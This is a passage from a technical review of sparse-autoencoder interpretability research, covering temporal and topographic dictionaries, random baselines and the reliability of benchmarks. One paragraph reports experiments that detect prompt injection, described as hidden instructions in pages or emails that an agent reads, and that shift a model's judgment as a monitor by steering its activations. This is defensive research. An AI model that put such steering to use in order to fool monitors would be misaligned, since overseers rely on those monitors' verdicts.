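For Temporal Feature Analysis, the descriptions cover only the new part. The comparison may be unfair to this method because its attention module has about a billion parameters and may need more data. The method matched flat SAEs when its designers trained it on twice as many tokens. The slow atoms of the Persistent SAE (the 1% with the largest λ) were harder to describe than the rest, scoring 0.79.

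### What averaging explains

Luo and colleagues point out that the Persistent SAE's low smoothness score comes partly from the formula, which multiplies every new coefficient by 1 − λ. Before averaging, the slow atoms' coefficients scored 0.26, rougher than the flat SAE's 0.14. These atoms flicker on and off, and only their states change slowly.

The same issue affects the test at topic boundaries, which used a sequence of four sentences on different subjects. The average cosine similarity between the Persistent SAE's slow states was 0.57 higher within a sentence than across sentences. This gap was 0.14 for the Temporal SAE's high-level atoms and only 0.03 for the Persistent SAE's coefficients before averaging. The Temporal SAE's codes weren't averaged either, so the comparison doesn't show that the Persistent SAE found better slow atoms.

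Another experiment separates the effect of averaging from that of training. The researchers took an already trained flat SAE and averaged its codes over time with the same formula. They then trained classifiers to identify the current subject in spliced MMLU questions, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Codes | Variance explained | Subject score, 1% of atoms | Subject score, all atoms |
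|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SAE | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Flat SAE, averaged with λ = 0.9 | 33% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Flat SAE, averaged with learned λ | 73% | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The 1% are random atoms in the first two rows and the slowest atoms in the last two. The researchers refitted the decoders of the averaged codes.

With all atoms available, a plain running average of a flat SAE identified subjects better than the Persistent SAE. Tracking the subject therefore does not by itself show that training discovered slow features, because averaging pools evidence from many tokens. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it combines accurate reconstruction with a small set of slow atoms that hold most of the subject information. A random 1% of its atoms scored only 0.56. Neither the loss nor the selection of the slowest atoms used subject labels.

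Luo and colleagues also tested the slow atoms on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. They ran Gemma on transcripts of another model's work and trained a classifier to recognise injections from the codes at the end of the suspicious text. Fast atoms and flat SAEs worked best at that point, but the slow states kept more of the signal up to 350 tokens later. States with timescales as short as those in the published examples can't have stored the signal for that long, so the same atoms must have become active again.

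They also asked Gemma whether an injection had occurred while pushing its activation along a direction built from each kind of atom. The slow atoms' direction shifted the answer the most, while flat SAE directions had small or negative effects. Averaging helped to choose the slow atoms' direction but was not used in the push, so the result is stronger evidence than the classifier scores that Gemma's judgment depends on these directions. However, the result concerns Gemma as an outside monitor, not the agent that read the injection.

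None of the three designs has been tested with a full shuffled-text control. Luo and colleagues used their spliced sentences only on flat SAEs, *Priors in Time* permuted raw activations, and Bhalla and colleagues report no such test. Training a Persistent SAE on spliced sentences would show how much of each λ depends on a lasting topic. The same text would be a weak control for a Temporal SAE, because splicing 20-token sentences leaves about 95% of neighbouring pairs intact. A better control would be to pair each token with one from an unrelated text and check whether the high-level atoms still identify subjects.

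## Spatial maps in modern neural networks

All the dictionaries so far, flat or structured, describe a network after training and leave it unchanged. Their atoms may form a grid even if the network contains none. Other researchers arrange the network itself, giving each unit a place on a sheet and training the network so that neighbouring units behave alike, as neighbouring cells in the brain often do. Training builds this organization into the network, so researchers can use such networks to test interpretability tools, knowing in advance that there is structure to find.

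### Graph penalties on dictionaries

Work on topographic ICA and the grid penalties of 2011 used image patches. An obvious next step would be to put the atoms of an SAE on a two-dimensional grid and train the SAE on a language model's activations, but there seem to be no published results for this. The closest work replaces the grid with a graph that specifies which pairs of atoms count as neighbours.

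Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025), in *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, describe one small experiment. They trained a crosscoder that uses activations at one layer of GPT-2 to reconstruct those at the next, and added the penalty

α Σ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)²

where the sum runs over neighbouring atoms i and j, and wᵢⱼ says how close they are. With three atoms in a row and weights of 1, the code (3, 3, 0) has a penalty of 9α and (3, 0, 3) has 18α. The code (2, 2, 2) has none. The penalty thus favours equal coefficients, which is stricter than topographic ICA's preference for neighbours that are active together.

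The graph crosscoder explained 93.5% of the variance, compared with 94.0% for one with an ordinary L1 penalty. Li and colleagues also checked how well the codes reproduced the graph. Among the 64 nearest neighbours according to the codes, 1.34% were neighbours in the graph, compared with 1.29% for L1. With 256 neighbours, L1 did better (5.47% against 5.28%), and it also scored slightly higher throughout on a second measure that takes ranking into account. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty aligns the codes with the graph, but there is practically no difference between the two crosscoders on these measures, even though training had rewarded agreement with the same graph. One reason may be that they built the graph from similarities between sentences and don't explain how neighbouring sentences translate into neighbouring atoms. About 85% of the atoms also never activated.

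*Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, by Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, uses a different graph penalty. It links neurons that are often active together and pushes each atom to give linked neurons similar weights. On Llama-3-8B, adding this penalty to an otherwise identical method raised a selective-refusal score by 20.1 and 16.8 points on two sets of harmful requests. This is evidence that the atoms are useful for steering, but the penalty does not relate the atoms to one another.

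*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses the positions of image patches as its grid, so the grid does not have to be guessed. It models the codes across an image as a smooth part plus a new part, much as Temporal Feature Analysis does across tokens. This relates the codes at different positions in the image but does not determine which atoms belong together.

AG-SAE learns each atom's parents during training, so it needs no graph fixed in advance. Shen and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 24 features: eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. It recovered every set of parents and rejected all 32 prepared false candidates. A flat SAE also found all 24 features, which shows that finding the right atoms doesn't reveal how they are related.

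On Gemma 2 2B, about 65% of AG-SAE's atoms had neither parents nor children. Some of these atoms may have relations that the method missed, because its criteria were strict and being a parent is a narrower relation than being a neighbour. A grid would still have given each of them several neighbours.

### Three ways to put a map in a network

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a language model similar to GPT-2 small, with 784 units at each layer's output. They placed these units on a sheet of 28 × 28 positions and added a spatial loss for every attention layer and every MLP layer (the two kinds of layer that alternate in a transformer):

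SL = ½(1 − corr(r, d))

For every pair of units, r contains the correlation between their activations and d contains the inverse of the distance between them. The loss is zero if r and d are perfectly correlated and one if they are perfectly anticorrelated.

For example, three units in a row have pairwise distances of 1, 1 and 2, so d is (1, 1, 0.5), with the outer pair last. If both adjacent pairs have a correlation of 0.8 and the outer pair has 0.2, r correlates perfectly with d and the loss is 0. If the first adjacent pair has 0.2 and the other two pairs have 0.8, corr(r, d) is −0.5 and the loss is 0.75. Correlations of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 also give a loss of 0, so neighbours only need to be more similar than distant units are.

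To save computation, Rathi and colleagues calculated the loss in five randomly chosen neighbourhoods per layer at each step. They also shuffled the positions separately for each layer, because otherwise the model reduced the loss by passing the same spatial pattern from one layer to the next. By the end of training, the model had acquired the map, with the spatial losses of all the layers adding up to 0.108, although a single layer could contribute as much as 1.

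*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) arranges weights instead of activations. It lays the units out on a sheet, so that the weights from each input form an image. Its loss, TopoLoss, rewards high cosine similarity between each image and a blurred copy. Blurring changes a smooth image very little, so neighbouring units come to have similar weights. A constant τ sets the strength of the loss. Deb and colleagues used TopoLoss in image classifiers and small language models.

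The Topoformer needs no extra loss because its design restricts the connections within the model. In an attention layer, each token has a query and a key, which are lists of numbers, and the product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. Normally each query entry is multiplied only by the corresponding key entry. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) arranges the entries on a grid and multiplies each key entry by the sum of the query entries around its position, a method called spatial querying. A second change, spatial reweighting, connects each output of the layer only to nearby positions.

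In a small model with spatial querying alone, maps appeared in the queries and keys but not in the layer's outputs. Adding spatial reweighting produced maps in the outputs too. So the maps appeared where the designers had restricted the connections, as one would expect if the restriction causes them.

### What the map costs

A map limits what a network can learn, and usually costs some performance.

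| Model | Measure | With map | Without map |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | Prediction loss on new text (lower is better) | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| Topoformer, 16 layers | GLUE language tests | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Topoformer, one layer, both changes | Accuracy on film reviews | 75% | 83% |

The difference for TopoLM means it gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on average (as a geometric mean). It also scored slightly lower than the ordinary model on BLiMP, a test of grammar, and about the same on GLUE. The Topoformer and its control both have a single attention head per layer. A standard model with several heads scored 78.1, so using only one head lowered the score nearly as much as adding the map did.

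Deb and colleagues report that their image classifiers performed 3% worse on ImageNet when they had maps in the same places as TDANN, an earlier topographic vision model whose performance dropped 6%. The drop grew with the strength of the map and reached 25% at the highest τ. Their smaller language models performed about as well on BLiMP with a map as without one.

The maps also made the networks easier to compress. Deb and colleagues shrank the sheets in a language model, much like lowering a photograph's resolution, and cut the parameters from 125.6 million to 102.3 million. The topographic models kept much more of their performance than the ordinary one, especially when the map was strong. This is good evidence that the map describes how the network works, since blending neighbours should do little harm only if they do similar jobs.

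### Similar weights and similar activations

Rewarding similarity between neighbours does not always produce a smooth map. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, trained small image classifiers with 121 units on an 11 × 11 grid. One loss encouraged each unit's incoming weights to resemble those of its immediate neighbours, and the other encouraged its activations to correlate with theirs. They trained ten networks for each loss at each of six strengths.

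Similar weights gave smooth maps, with patches of units that responded alike. Similar activations gave stripes of alternating high and low values, and by a standard measure these maps were less smooth than those of an ordinary network with its units in arbitrary positions.

Training with the activation loss made some neighbouring units near-copies of each other, which lowered the average penalty and left the rest of the layer free to tell handwritten digits apart. At the strongest setting, about 21% of all pairs of units had almost perfectly correlated activations, compared with 12% under the weight loss, while many other pairs were unrelated. The weight loss even produced higher correlations between neighbours' activations than the activation loss, which rewarded them directly. All the units receive the same inputs, so those with similar weights respond similarly.

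Truong and Hasson point out that losses like TopoLM's avoid the stripes because they also require distant units to be less similar. When the researchers tried a loss of this type, they got very different maps. Such a loss is less useful as a scientific tool because it directly requires clusters, so finding them is not a discovery.

The smooth maps had some benefits. On the digits, adding noise to the final layer's weights reduced accuracy by 5 to 10% with the weight loss and by 10 to 20% with the activation loss. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the weight loss lowered ordinary accuracy from 78% to 74–77%.

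The stripes qualify the idea that a map is real by construction, because the designer knows that the network was trained for some spatial organization but has to measure which one it learned. Dictionary learning allows the same shortcut. The graph penalty of Li and colleagues is zero for two atoms whose coefficients are always equal, so near-duplicate atoms would incur very little penalty. Topographic ICA rules out such duplicates by keeping its components uncorrelated.

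### Comparisons with the brain

Most of these networks come from neuroscience, where the aim is to explain why the brain has maps. Rathi and colleagues searched TopoLM for a counterpart of the brain's language areas, which respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of invented words. The units with this preference formed several clusters, and most of the clusters shared a similar pattern of responses across four kinds of text, as the language areas do. The order of the four kinds, ranked by strength of response, mostly matched the order found in people. TopoLM also had separate clusters for nouns and verbs, as the cortex does. It learned only from text, with no brain recordings.

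Finding clusters is weak evidence, since the spatial loss rewards them. The loss did not specify what the clusters would contain, but if responses change smoothly across a sheet, nearly any distinction the units make will show up as patches. The noun and verb clustering was moderate in the units themselves and became strong after Rathi and colleagues blurred the sheet to imitate a brain scanner, a step that makes any map look more clustered.

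TopoLM did about as well as the ordinary model on Brain-Score, which measures how well a model's activations predict brain recordings. The spatial loss made the arrangement of TopoLM's units more like the brain's, but it did not noticeably improve its predictions of brain recordings.

Deb and colleagues found that their image models, called TopoNets, matched brain data better than TDANN did. After adjusting for noise, the correlation with individual points in brain scans was 0.60 for a TopoNet and 0.54 for TDANN. On Brain-Score, the TopoNet scored clearly higher in V2 (0.30 against 0.18) and inferotemporal cortex (0.57 against 0.43), and slightly higher in two other visual areas. These results can't show that a map improves the match, because both models have maps and only the TopoNet learned with labels.

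Binhuraib and colleagues compared the main patterns of variation on the Topoformer's sheet with those in people's language areas as they processed sentences, and report that the two can be aligned. They also tested the sheet with eight kinds of contrast between sentences. Contrasts in meaning, such as living versus lifeless things, formed strong patterns, while grammatical contrasts, such as subject-verb agreement, formed weak ones. Even for the strong contrasts, overall activity was very similar for both kinds of sentence, so the patches have slight preferences and are not separate modules.

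### Fitting an SAE to a network with a map

In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, a paper for ICML 2026, Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza combined the two lines of research. They trained vision transformers on 100 classes of photographs, using TopoLoss at several strengths, denoted α. Vision transformers process patches of an image as a language model processes tokens. They then fitted SAEs to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

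They first used activation patching to check whether clusters on the sheet matter to the network's behaviour. This method copies the activations of some units from one run of the network into another and measures how much of the first run's behaviour this reproduces. A set of units is causally sufficient to the extent that copying it alone reproduces that behaviour. At α = 1.0, clusters were 2.79 times as sufficient as random sets of the same size, and the advantage grew steadily with α.

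The abstract gives this ratio only for α = 1.0, not for a network trained without the loss, so we can't say how much of it the loss caused. The ratio to expect without the loss depends on how one picks the clusters. In an ordinary network, positions on a sheet are arbitrary, so a cluster chosen by position alone is a random set of units and the ratio should be about 1. If one chooses clusters by what their units respond to, the ratio could be well above 1 even without a map. The steady rise with α is better evidence that the loss had an effect.

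Three further results concern what the usual tools detected:

- Scores for how interpretable single neurons are did not change.
- The SAE used 11% fewer active atoms per input.
- The share of dead atoms rose 19-fold.

Ranka and colleagues take the first result to mean that single-neuron scores miss a real gain in interpretability. The scores may also be accurate for individual neurons. TopoLoss rewards a unit for resembling its neighbours, and a patch of units that all respond to the same three unrelated things fully satisfies this objective. Concentrating a behaviour in one place makes it easier to locate, but researchers still have to work out what the units there do.

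The other two results show that the SAE changed when the network did, possibly because smoother maps leave fewer independent directions. Deb and colleagues found that the effective number of dimensions in a network's activations fell as its map became smoother, and Truong and Hasson found the same at all but the weakest settings. An SAE might then need fewer atoms and leave the rest unused. But dead atoms can also result from training settings that suit one network better than another. The size of the change is unclear too, since a 19-fold rise could take the share of dead atoms from 0.1% to 1.9% or from 4% to 76%.

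A researcher couldn't tell from a flat SAE's reconstruction error or sparsity that the network contains a map. A flat SAE can't learn the positions of units, because nothing in its training depends on them. Reordering the network's units and the entries of every atom in the same way leaves the codes, reconstruction error and sparsity unchanged. The map affects the SAE only through the correlations it creates among units. Two networks with the same correlations, one with similar units side by side and the other with them scattered, would give equivalent dictionaries. A lack of spatial organization in a flat dictionary is therefore no evidence that the network has none.

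One could still look for the map post hoc. Each atom has one number per unit, so a researcher who knows where the units are can plot these numbers on the sheet and measure how smooth the pattern is. Scrambling the positions would provide a null model. The SAE should be ordinary, because a penalty like that of Yeon and colleagues would tend to make the atoms smooth by itself.

The result of this test also depends on which activations are used. In TopoLM, every layer has its own shuffled sheet and adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream mixes 24 differently arranged maps. An atom learned from the stream could look disordered on every sheet even though each layer is well organized. Training the SAE on a single layer's output, before it is added to the stream, would be a fairer test.

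## Random baselines and the organization of flat dictionaries

Training a flat dictionary involves no grouping penalty or other reward for arranging its atoms, yet researchers have found clusters and other patterns in trained dictionaries. These patterns may come from the text or from the way an SAE divides up activations. One way to check is to run the same methods on random networks and random dictionaries.

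### Parallelograms and clusters

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns, including parallelograms, among the atoms of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. If a network always represented "capital of" as the same vector offset, the difference between the atoms for Vienna and Austria would equal the difference between those for Bern and Switzerland, and the four atoms would form a parallelogram. A first search through the differences between atoms found mostly noise.

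They then studied the model's own activations for single words in an early layer, where the differences mainly reflected word length. To remove such distractions, they used linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate known groups, such as country–capital pairs, while keeping each group tight. This made the parallelograms much clearer, but some tightening was bound to happen because the method uses the group labels. The clearer parallelograms are also in the model's activations, not among the SAE's atoms.

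The evidence for larger clusters is better. Li and colleagues ran Gemma on 50,000 documents and recorded which of an SAE's 16,000 atoms were active within the same stretch of 256 tokens. They scored each pair with the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. For example, if two atoms are each active in 20 of 100 stretches, we would expect them to be active together in 4 by chance, which gives a phi of 0. If they are active together in 10, phi is 0.375.

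A clustering algorithm sorted the atoms using only these scores. With two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose cluster split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. Atoms in the same cluster also tended to point in similar directions, although the algorithm had not used their directions.

Li and colleagues tested this link between activity and direction against two null models:

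- They clustered the atoms again by direction and measured how well the two clusterings agreed. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the agreement with shuffled labels.
- They trained a classifier to predict an atom's cluster from its direction. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy with random directions.

These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the link is. With 16,000 atoms, even a weak link can be many standard deviations from zero.

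The SAE could also have created some of the link. Suppose all activations on code share a component that other activations lack. An SAE can add a little of this component to many of its code atoms instead of using a separate atom for it. Those atoms would then point in similar directions and be active in the same documents, even if the network handled their features separately. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms.

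### Atoms that are active together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for smaller clusters of atoms in SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair of atoms by the number of tokens on which both were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. They then removed weak links until no cluster had more than 200 atoms.

One cluster in GPT-2 has eight atoms. Seven respond to one day of the week each. The eighth looks like a second atom for Tuesday, but when it is active alongside one of the others, it marks a day name with no space in front of it. Someone who examined this atom alone would probably mislabel it. A cluster in Gemma responds to the word "of" and has atoms for "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" atom is stronger than the "all of" atom for "many of" and weaker for "almost all of".

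Clarke and colleagues picked out these clusters by inspecting plots, so the examples show that meaningful clusters exist but not how common they are. The method can also miss related atoms. For example, it found a cluster for the number words "two" to "ten" but left out an atom for "one" because that atom was rarely active with the others, even though it closely matched a general direction for number words.

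They also compared how often pairs of atoms were active on the same token with how often this would happen if the atoms were independent. For example, if one atom is active on 1% of tokens and another on 2%, independent atoms would coincide on 0.02%. Many pairs coincided less often than predicted, and some more often. As the GPT-2 SAEs grew from 768 to 49,152 atoms, pairs that coincided more often than predicted became less common and the clusters shrank. This makes sense if a small dictionary has to combine a few broad atoms to describe a token, while a large one has an atom for the specific case. The number and size of the clusters therefore depend partly on the size of the dictionary, not on GPT-2 alone.

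### Why unrewarded structure is better evidence

L1 and TopK don't reward clusters, so a cluster in a flat dictionary is better evidence about the activations than blockwise activity under a group lasso. But clusters can have causes other than the network's learned computation. Code contains different tokens from prose, so even a network that has learned nothing will have different activations on the two, and an SAE trained on it might well have a cluster for code. Li and colleagues' null models shuffle the dictionary's labels and directions, so they can't rule this out. Training the same SAE on a network with random weights would test it directly.

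### SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but scored single atoms rather than clusters. They trained TopK SAEs on the ordinary models and on several kinds of random ones. In some, they randomized every weight, and in another they kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

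They then scored each sampled atom by how well a written description predicted which tokens would activate it. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. A control that used a new random vector for every occurrence of a token scored close to chance.

Atoms from the random control may be easy to describe because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find an atom for that word. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens activated each atom. In trained networks, atoms in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas atoms in random networks mostly responded to one token or a few in both early and late layers.

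Accurate descriptions alone are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned, and so is an easily described theme in a block. Trained and random networks still differed in the range of tokens and, in the chess experiments, in board reconstruction.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. They used three baselines:

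- With a frozen decoder, the atoms keep their random starting directions, and the encoder learns when to activate them.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that score the atoms stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the atoms' directions.

The baselines were compared with fully trained SAEs on three measures besides reconstruction. Interpretability is the accuracy of written descriptions of the atoms. Sparse probing tests how well one or a few atoms identify a property such as sentiment. Causal editing replaces some of the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then tests whether the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

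The best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing. The best baseline was not the same for all three measures. The table gives separate results for SAEs with 73,728 atoms, about 160 of them active per token, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Causal editing |
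|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 for one-atom probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The gaps in the table are wider for five atoms than for one, so tests that use several atoms may better detect what an SAE has learned.

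The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Probing depends on when atoms are active, which an SAE with a frozen decoder still learns. In a soft-frozen decoder, each atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to a random starting direction, so the atom can move substantially towards it. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.68, so this movement is probably not the main explanation.

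An edit that does nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because it fails to move Paris to Japan but leaves everything else correct. Compared with that, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is a small effect and the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is a large one. In a later layer of Gemma, even the trained SAE scored only 0.51, so its close agreement with the baselines there is little evidence about the quality of either.

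In a second evaluation, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four kinds of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

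The Matryoshka SAE's levels shifted its recovery slightly towards features of medium frequency, so it recovered fewer of the most common ones. The features were independent and had no hierarchy, so this isn't a fair test of the levels. But it shows that a structured dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when most of its atoms are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual measures, not as a verdict on SAEs.

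### Noise in the benchmarks

A difference of 0.03 is also hard to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests in SAEBench, a standard collection, five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. From the variation, Chanin calculated that two single scores must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable in ordinary one-atom probing, which uses five datasets. The threshold was 0.004 for a version with 113 datasets and 0.016 for interpretability. A probing gap of 0.69 against 0.72 would therefore be within the noise of a single run. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, and that gap was still not significant.

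Some tests have worse problems than noise. One measures whether removing a few atoms eliminates a classifier's bias. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on this test, and on Gemma, scores often fell as training continued.

Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of levels, with three seeds each. The differences between versions exceeded random variation on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different version scored best with each seed. A researcher who compares similar structured designs using one seed each may therefore be picking the design with the luckiest seed. The audit didn't cover absorption, so it doesn't cast doubt on the large difference in absorption between Matryoshka and flat SAEs.

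### Agreement between seeds

A feature is less likely to be an accident if it appears in two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 atoms for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

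Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They paired the atoms of TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M one to one and found an average similarity of about 0.80, with 0.96 for the most common atoms and 0.51 for the rarest. This average is hard to compare with the earlier figure, because that figure is a share of atoms and the models and dictionary sizes differ.

Dictionaries from different training runs can disagree even when their atoms are accurate. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 atoms on artificial data with 80 features. The dictionaries had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other, because the spare atoms differed between runs.

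Sometimes individual atoms change between training runs while the space they cover stays much the same. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that an atom reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Removing atoms that nearly always reappeared damaged the reconstruction far more than removing atoms that almost never did. But the unstable atoms of different runs covered similar subspaces, just as different pairs of axes can span the same plane.

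The group lasso has this freedom within a block, so a fair comparison of grouped dictionaries should match subspaces rather than single atoms. The comparison also needs a chance level, because the unstable atoms that Gerasimov and colleagues studied spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and two regions that large would overlap considerably even if unrelated.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that atoms in flat dictionaries were more likely to reappear in other dictionaries if they had close neighbours in their own. They had expected isolated atoms to be the most stable. As a null model, they rotated the second dictionary at random, which keeps the angles between its atoms but destroys any match with the first. After the rotation, crowding no longer predicted which atoms reappeared. In the real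 dictionaries, matched atoms were also active on mostly the same tokens, so the crowded atoms' matches weren't just accidents of proximity.

However, agreement depends heavily on the settings. Lim and colleagues found that about 64% of atoms were stable when 64 atoms were active per token, but only 3% were stable when 256 were active.

The training method can also raise agreement between runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines SAEs that build their atoms from a fixed set of points in the data. Every run of such an SAE starts with the same atoms, unlike runs of an ordinary SAE, so comparing the two exaggerates the benefit of the constraint. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports higher agreement from tying each atom's encoder weights to its direction. An imposed grouping could also make runs agree because they all share the same restriction.

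Random dictionaries give a useful lower limit for agreement scores. With 8,192 random atoms in 512 dimensions, the best match for any given direction has a cosine of about 0.17. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting every agreement score next to such a baseline. In short training runs, the similarity between seeds was within 1.5% of the random level, even though the reconstruction error seemed to have settled.

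### Testing one grouped dictionary

Suppose a researcher trains a group lasso dictionary, with four atoms in each block, on a middle layer of a language model. A reviewer finds a clear theme in 70% of the blocks, and one block contains the months in calendar order. The researcher wants to claim that these blocks are units in the model.

The first test applies the same penalty to shuffled groups. Shuffling the dictionary's own atoms before training would be uninformative, and shuffling them afterwards would favour the original blocks, so the researcher uses a separately trained flat dictionary. They sort its atoms into groups of four that match the learned blocks as closely as possible, then make shuffled groups by swapping atoms of similar frequency between groups. They keep the atoms fixed, compute codes for new text under each grouping, and compare the sum of error and penalty.

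If the learned grouping gives a lower total than the shuffled groups, it captures a pattern of joint activity that also exists outside the dictionary that suggested it. That pattern could still come from the text, as when legal vocabulary and long sentences occur together. If the shuffled groups do equally well, the themes the reviewer saw are weak evidence for the blocks. A tie would be less conclusive for the months, because a flat dictionary may have one atom per month, and atoms that are never active together gain nothing from sharing a group.

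To find out how much comes from the text, the researcher trains the same grouped dictionary on a network with random weights. If the reviewer finds themes in 65% of those blocks, the text and the penalty explain most of the original 70%. If the figure drops to 10%, most of the themes depend on what the network learned. A second version keeps the learned embeddings and randomizes the other weights. If calendar order appears there but not in the fully random network, the embeddings already contain the order, and the middle layer may just be passing it on.

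The researcher should also train the dictionary with several seeds, varying both the starting weights and the order of the data, and compare the blocks' subspaces with those of random blocks. If the same month subspace appears in every run, it doesn't depend on the seed, even if the four atoms inside it differ. If the months fit into one block in two runs but split across two blocks in three others, the activations don't determine where the block ends. Even perfect agreement could result from the penalty and block size, which are the same in every run. Repeating the runs with blocks of three and six atoms would show whether the result depends on block size.

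The last test is causal, because the earlier ones don't show that the model uses the block. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The month after March is" and replaces the contents of the month block with its contents from the same prompt with July in place of March. If the answer changes from April to August and the model's other predictions stay the same, the model uses the information in the block. If nothing changes, the block may describe information that the model doesn't use at that point, or the model may have another copy of it elsewhere.

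A successful edit is evidence that the block is a better unit than its parts only if it works better than the same edit made with each of two baselines: an equal number of coefficients from a flat dictionary, and a grouped dictionary whose atoms stay at random directions. The researcher can also compare the effect of changing the whole block with the summed effects of changing its atoms one at a time. Networks are nonlinear, so these will differ somewhat even for unrelated atoms. The difference supports the block only if it is clearly larger than for random sets of four atoms with edits of the same size.
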